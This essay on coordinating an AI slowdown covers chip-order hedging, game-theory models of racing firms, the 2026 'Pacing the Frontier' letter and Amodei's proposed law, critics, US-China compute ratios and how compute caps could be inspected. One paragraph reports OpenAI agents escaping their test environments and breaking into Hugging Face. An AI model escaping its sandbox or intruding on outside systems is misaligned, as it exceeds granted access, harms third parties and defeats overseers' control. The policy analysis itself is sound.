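Delaying chip orders reduces spending if demand falls short. Suppose labs plan ten data centers at $10 billion each, and demand turns out to fill only five. If they had ordered everything upfront, they would have spent $100 billion. If they had built all ten buildings for $2 billion each and bought $8 billion of chips for each of the five they needed, they would have spent $60 billion. But if demand filled all ten, every lab would want chips in the same month. A lab that expects this shortage has a reason to order early, which gives its competitors a reason to order early too.

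Cancellable contracts could also slow the boom by making data centers harder to finance. A bank will lend more against a tenant that must pay for 20 years than against one that can leave in 90 days. If all labs insisted on easy exits, developers would borrow less and build less. The data centers they did build might also empty quickly in a bad quarter, when several labs cancelled at once.

Caution at each company doesn't make the industry cautious. Amodei refused to order $1 trillion of compute a year for Anthropic, but in the same interview he estimated that the industry would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, which would mean around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the companies would together be paying $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. If revenue came late, they would all be short of money at the same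 time.

These hedges also don't slow research. They determine who loses money if AI pays off late, and flexible chips give a lab more compute for research when customer demand is lower than expected. A lab can protect itself against bankruptcy and still believe it has to move as fast as it can. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

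## Can competitors slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when someone asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, because nobody can hold a company to a promise whose condition hasn't been met. But honest executives would also say this if each wanted to slow down and none could safely go first.

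Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with these remarks and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits forever.

If the danger is large enough, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too, so the problem becomes one of coordination, as in Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries. Coordination is easy if both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see each other's decisions immediately. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and will soon have no reason to continue. The race ends, at the latest, when a firm wouldn't find further progress worth the danger even if its rival had already stopped. This can be later than the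 two firms would choose together, because each ignores the profits its progress takes from the other.

### Slow news and low trust

Real companies can't see each other's decisions immediately. In one of the paper's examples, reading its unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's lowers them at 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. If a firm takes a year on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the paper's formulas give these values for each $1 of current annual profit:

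| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | $10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it notices | $6.88 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it notices | $4.68 |
| Neither ever stops | $1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | $0.74 |

Firms can keep racing toward disaster if stopping first is worth less than $1.18. In this example, that happens only if they take more than 15 years on average to notice a stop, and even then stopping together is also a stable outcome. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for a race this dangerous. With faster detection, the firms eventually stop, but each would rather the other went first, so they can lose some time waiting for each other.

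Distrust does much more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops, whatever happens. At low enough trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Better monitoring can even make things worse, as the example shows when each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

| Average time to notice a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stopping together is stable, but so is racing |
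| 1 year | Both firms race until disaster |
| 6 months | A firm gains by stopping first |

Faster monitoring helps by shortening the time that a firm is exposed after stopping first, but it also makes it less risky for a firm to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If proof takes three years to arrive, a firm that waits for it will probably run into disaster, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. If proof takes one year, waiting looks better, so both firms wait and neither stops. At six months, the reward for stopping first is finally large enough for a firm to stop without waiting for proof.

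In the example, faster monitoring backfires only in a narrow range, when trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the danger were 40% lower, the range would be about 34% to 42%. Governments whose trust in each other is above the range have no reason to fear better inspections. Deeply hostile ones might do better to wait for a large improvement in monitoring than to settle for a small one.

A firm can also benefit from stopping when trust is far too low for stopping to be effective. With a one-year delay, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is at least 11% likely to be rational rather than reckless. But if each firm is 11% likely to be rational, the chance that both are is only about 1%. Even if each is 90% likely to be rational, the chance is 81%.

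The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing technology stays dangerous, a firm has to consider how much danger further progress would add. The firm has no reason to stop if the risk is severe but no longer growing, and a firm that already expects a disaster has little left to protect by stopping.

### Slowing down without stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists' September paper, models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than AI can advance. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and firms can avoid it by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

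The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Suppose profits respond to progress as before, the discount rate is 30%, and safety research moves at half the top speed of AI. If being ahead brings less than about a 12% chance of disaster a year, the firms race. Above about 22%, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between these figures, both are stable, and the firms could end up in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research makes AI safer, and it also makes cooperation easier because it lowers both thresholds.

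Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if the other cheats. The threat works less well when companies keep their newest models secret, because a cheater gains a lead before anyone responds. If safety moves at half speed and models stay hidden for six months, a cheater gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. With the same numbers, the longest delay that pacing can survive is:

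| Yearly chance of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| 12% | Less than 2 months |
| 13% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make firms want to cooperate. The paper suggests that having outside evaluators such as METR work inside companies could shorten the delay.

In both papers, rivals with purely selfish aims can slow down together only if they think the shared danger is large, and a race can continue even when both sides would prefer to end it. The papers differ on the effect of better information because the September paper assumes that both firms are rational and that each knows the other is, which removes the problem of trust.

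Neither paper models more than two firms. A real agreement would need at least five American developers and several Chinese ones, and each additional company raises the chance that one of them is reckless. In Gan's three-company model, one lab slowing down alone removes little of the danger.

### What people tried in 2026

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. The letter didn't call for an immediate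 slowdown, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

Events over the summer made the question more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The White House accord followed on September 29, with safety audits but no limit on the speed of development.

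In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments from frontier developers, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would slow a fast race more than a slow one. If a company builds a much stronger model every six months, a 75-day wait makes each cycle about 40% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would make it three and a half times as long. This is sensible because the rule would matter most in an intelligence explosion. But a company could use the wait for other research, and the law would apply only in the United States.

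The American and Chinese governments have agreed on less. Their dialogue on "super intelligence" covers serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down. It could still give each government evidence about whether the other is reckless, because each would see how the other behaves when something goes wrong.

### The critics' case

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He was accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

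The charge is plausible. If complying with the law cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone could also preserve Anthropic's lead.

Yet the same waiting period would most hurt the company whose AI speeds up its research the most, and the best public evidence of such a speed-up comes from Anthropic. A rule can also benefit both the company that proposes it and the public. The law's effect on smaller companies is a better test, and Congress could reduce the burden on them by applying the rules only to developers that spend above a certain amount on research.

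In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States got an overwhelming advantage. Another objection is that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that the American government would control it. These are good objections to tying a slowdown to American dominance, though they don't weaken the case for the slowdown itself.

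Many Americans would probably welcome slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The poll didn't cover whether they would accept a slowdown if China kept going.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The strongest reply to fear of China is that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026) makes this case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought. Parrack would cap the computing power that companies use for frontier research while letting them keep selling AI.

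Part of the argument for slowing down is that racing also wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also give American companies time to secure their models, since a lead is worth little if China can quickly steal them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

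How far a leading American lab could slow down depends partly on its advantage in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, Parrack thinks the American lab's research would be only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The lab could therefore give up much of its research compute and still keep pace.

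The United States would also have far more AI at work in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. If five American labs each matched China's entire research effort, the United States would still have 13 times as much.

Other estimates of the American advantage are mostly somewhat lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates roughly seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one for a similar argument. At RAND's ratio, a leading American lab would have about 2.5 times its Chinese counterpart's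 compute, which would still be enough for it to slow down considerably.

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. To see how serious the first two are, one can calculate how much research compute a leading American lab could give up before it had no more than its Chinese rival, assuming that each uses the same share of its chips for research.

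| Situation | American lab's compute compared with its rival's | Share it could give up |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 71% |
| China's compute doubles | 1.75 times | 43% |
| China pools its compute against one of five equal American labs | 1.8 times | 44% |
| Both | 0.9 times | None |

Either problem alone leaves room for a substantial slowdown, but both together leave none. The best response is for American labs to slow down now and speed up again if China starts pooling its chips or imports many more. The labs could also pool some of their own chips, though as competitors they would find that difficult.

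The third objection depends on how quickly the United States would notice its mistake. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. If American labs advanced at half China's speed, a six-month lead would last a year. If American intelligence took six months to notice, half the lead would remain, and the United States would still have more chips to help it regain the rest. This is reassuring if progress is steady, but less so if a Chinese lab could automate its research during those six months.

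Parrack's argument is mainly about whether the United States could safely slow down by itself. It gives China less reason to join. If China accepted the same pace, it would remain behind in models and have a ninth of the chips. The export controls that make an American slowdown safe are also among the policies that Chinese writers blame for destroying trust. Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely if the United States keeps its compute advantage. That advantage may help get China to negotiate, since a country that is behind gains more from slowing the leader. But Chinese officials could also decide to sign nothing until they have caught up.

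### What inspectors would need to see

Any agreement between countries would need a limit that outsiders could check. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors verify the figures. A cap would then shift compute away from research on stronger models. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so slowing down doesn't leave its chips idle. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

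Auditors working under American law could demand records and interview engineers, but Americans would be much less willing to let Chinese inspectors into their data centers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain this reluctance by arguing that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look nearly the same and both are spread through much of the economy and the armed forces.

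Because of the first problem, inspectors can't learn much from outside and need to look at the software. Because of the second, they would learn far too much once inside. An inspector at a nuclear power plant discovers little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but one who examined an AI company's algorithms, training data and customers could learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI models wouldn't work.

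One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on separate hardware or give them technical markers that inspectors could recognize. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Rockets offer a partial precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

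This would help with a treaty on weapons, but it would do little to slow frontier research. A company may train a much stronger model with no military purpose, and that model could be just as dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe also expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies want publicity. That assumption looks less reliable now that the leading labs keep their strongest models to themselves.

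A limit on compute avoids part of the dead zone, because inspectors can count chips without reading any software. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, but the check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries agree to use no more than 15% of their compute for frontier research, and inspectors can't detect a violation until a country uses 25%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, a cheater could do research about 29% faster than the agreement allows. The advantage would be small over a few months but substantial after several years. A short, renewable agreement could therefore work with much weaker inspections than a permanent one.

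### How hedging affects an agreement

A country that can survive being cheated can take more risks for an agreement. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops while its rival never does gets $0.74 instead of the $1.18 it would have got by racing, a loss of 44 cents. With a one-year delay in noticing, if resilience halved that loss, the trust needed to stop first would fall from about 11% to 6%. Backup systems and hardened networks reduce such losses without making a country much more threatening. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also notes that many resilience measures pose little or no danger to rivals.

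Spare computing capacity has a more mixed effect. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and each needs six months to notice cheating. A country that secretly returns to full speed gains three months of progress before it is noticed. If it also has enough idle chips to run at one and a half times full speed, it gains six months, which doubles the reward for cheating. But the other country's reserve makes cheating less attractive, because that country can more credibly threaten to race in response. An agreement could survive if both countries have similar reserves, but would be fragile if only one has a reserve.

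Mueller argues that rewards for keeping an agreement also work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side complies. By that standard, renting China computing power in American data centers would be better than selling it chips, because the United States could cut off the rental after a violation, while China would keep any chips it had bought. Liability and prize-sharing could further reduce the temptation to break an agreement, but both need someone to enforce them.

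Prepared sites without chips would be a less dangerous reserve than idle chips, which their owner could use for a secret research project the same day. The owner of an empty data center would first have to fill it with chips, and inspectors can watch the deliveries. If filling it takes six months and inspectors visit every two months, the other side would learn of the breach at least four months before the whole site was running.
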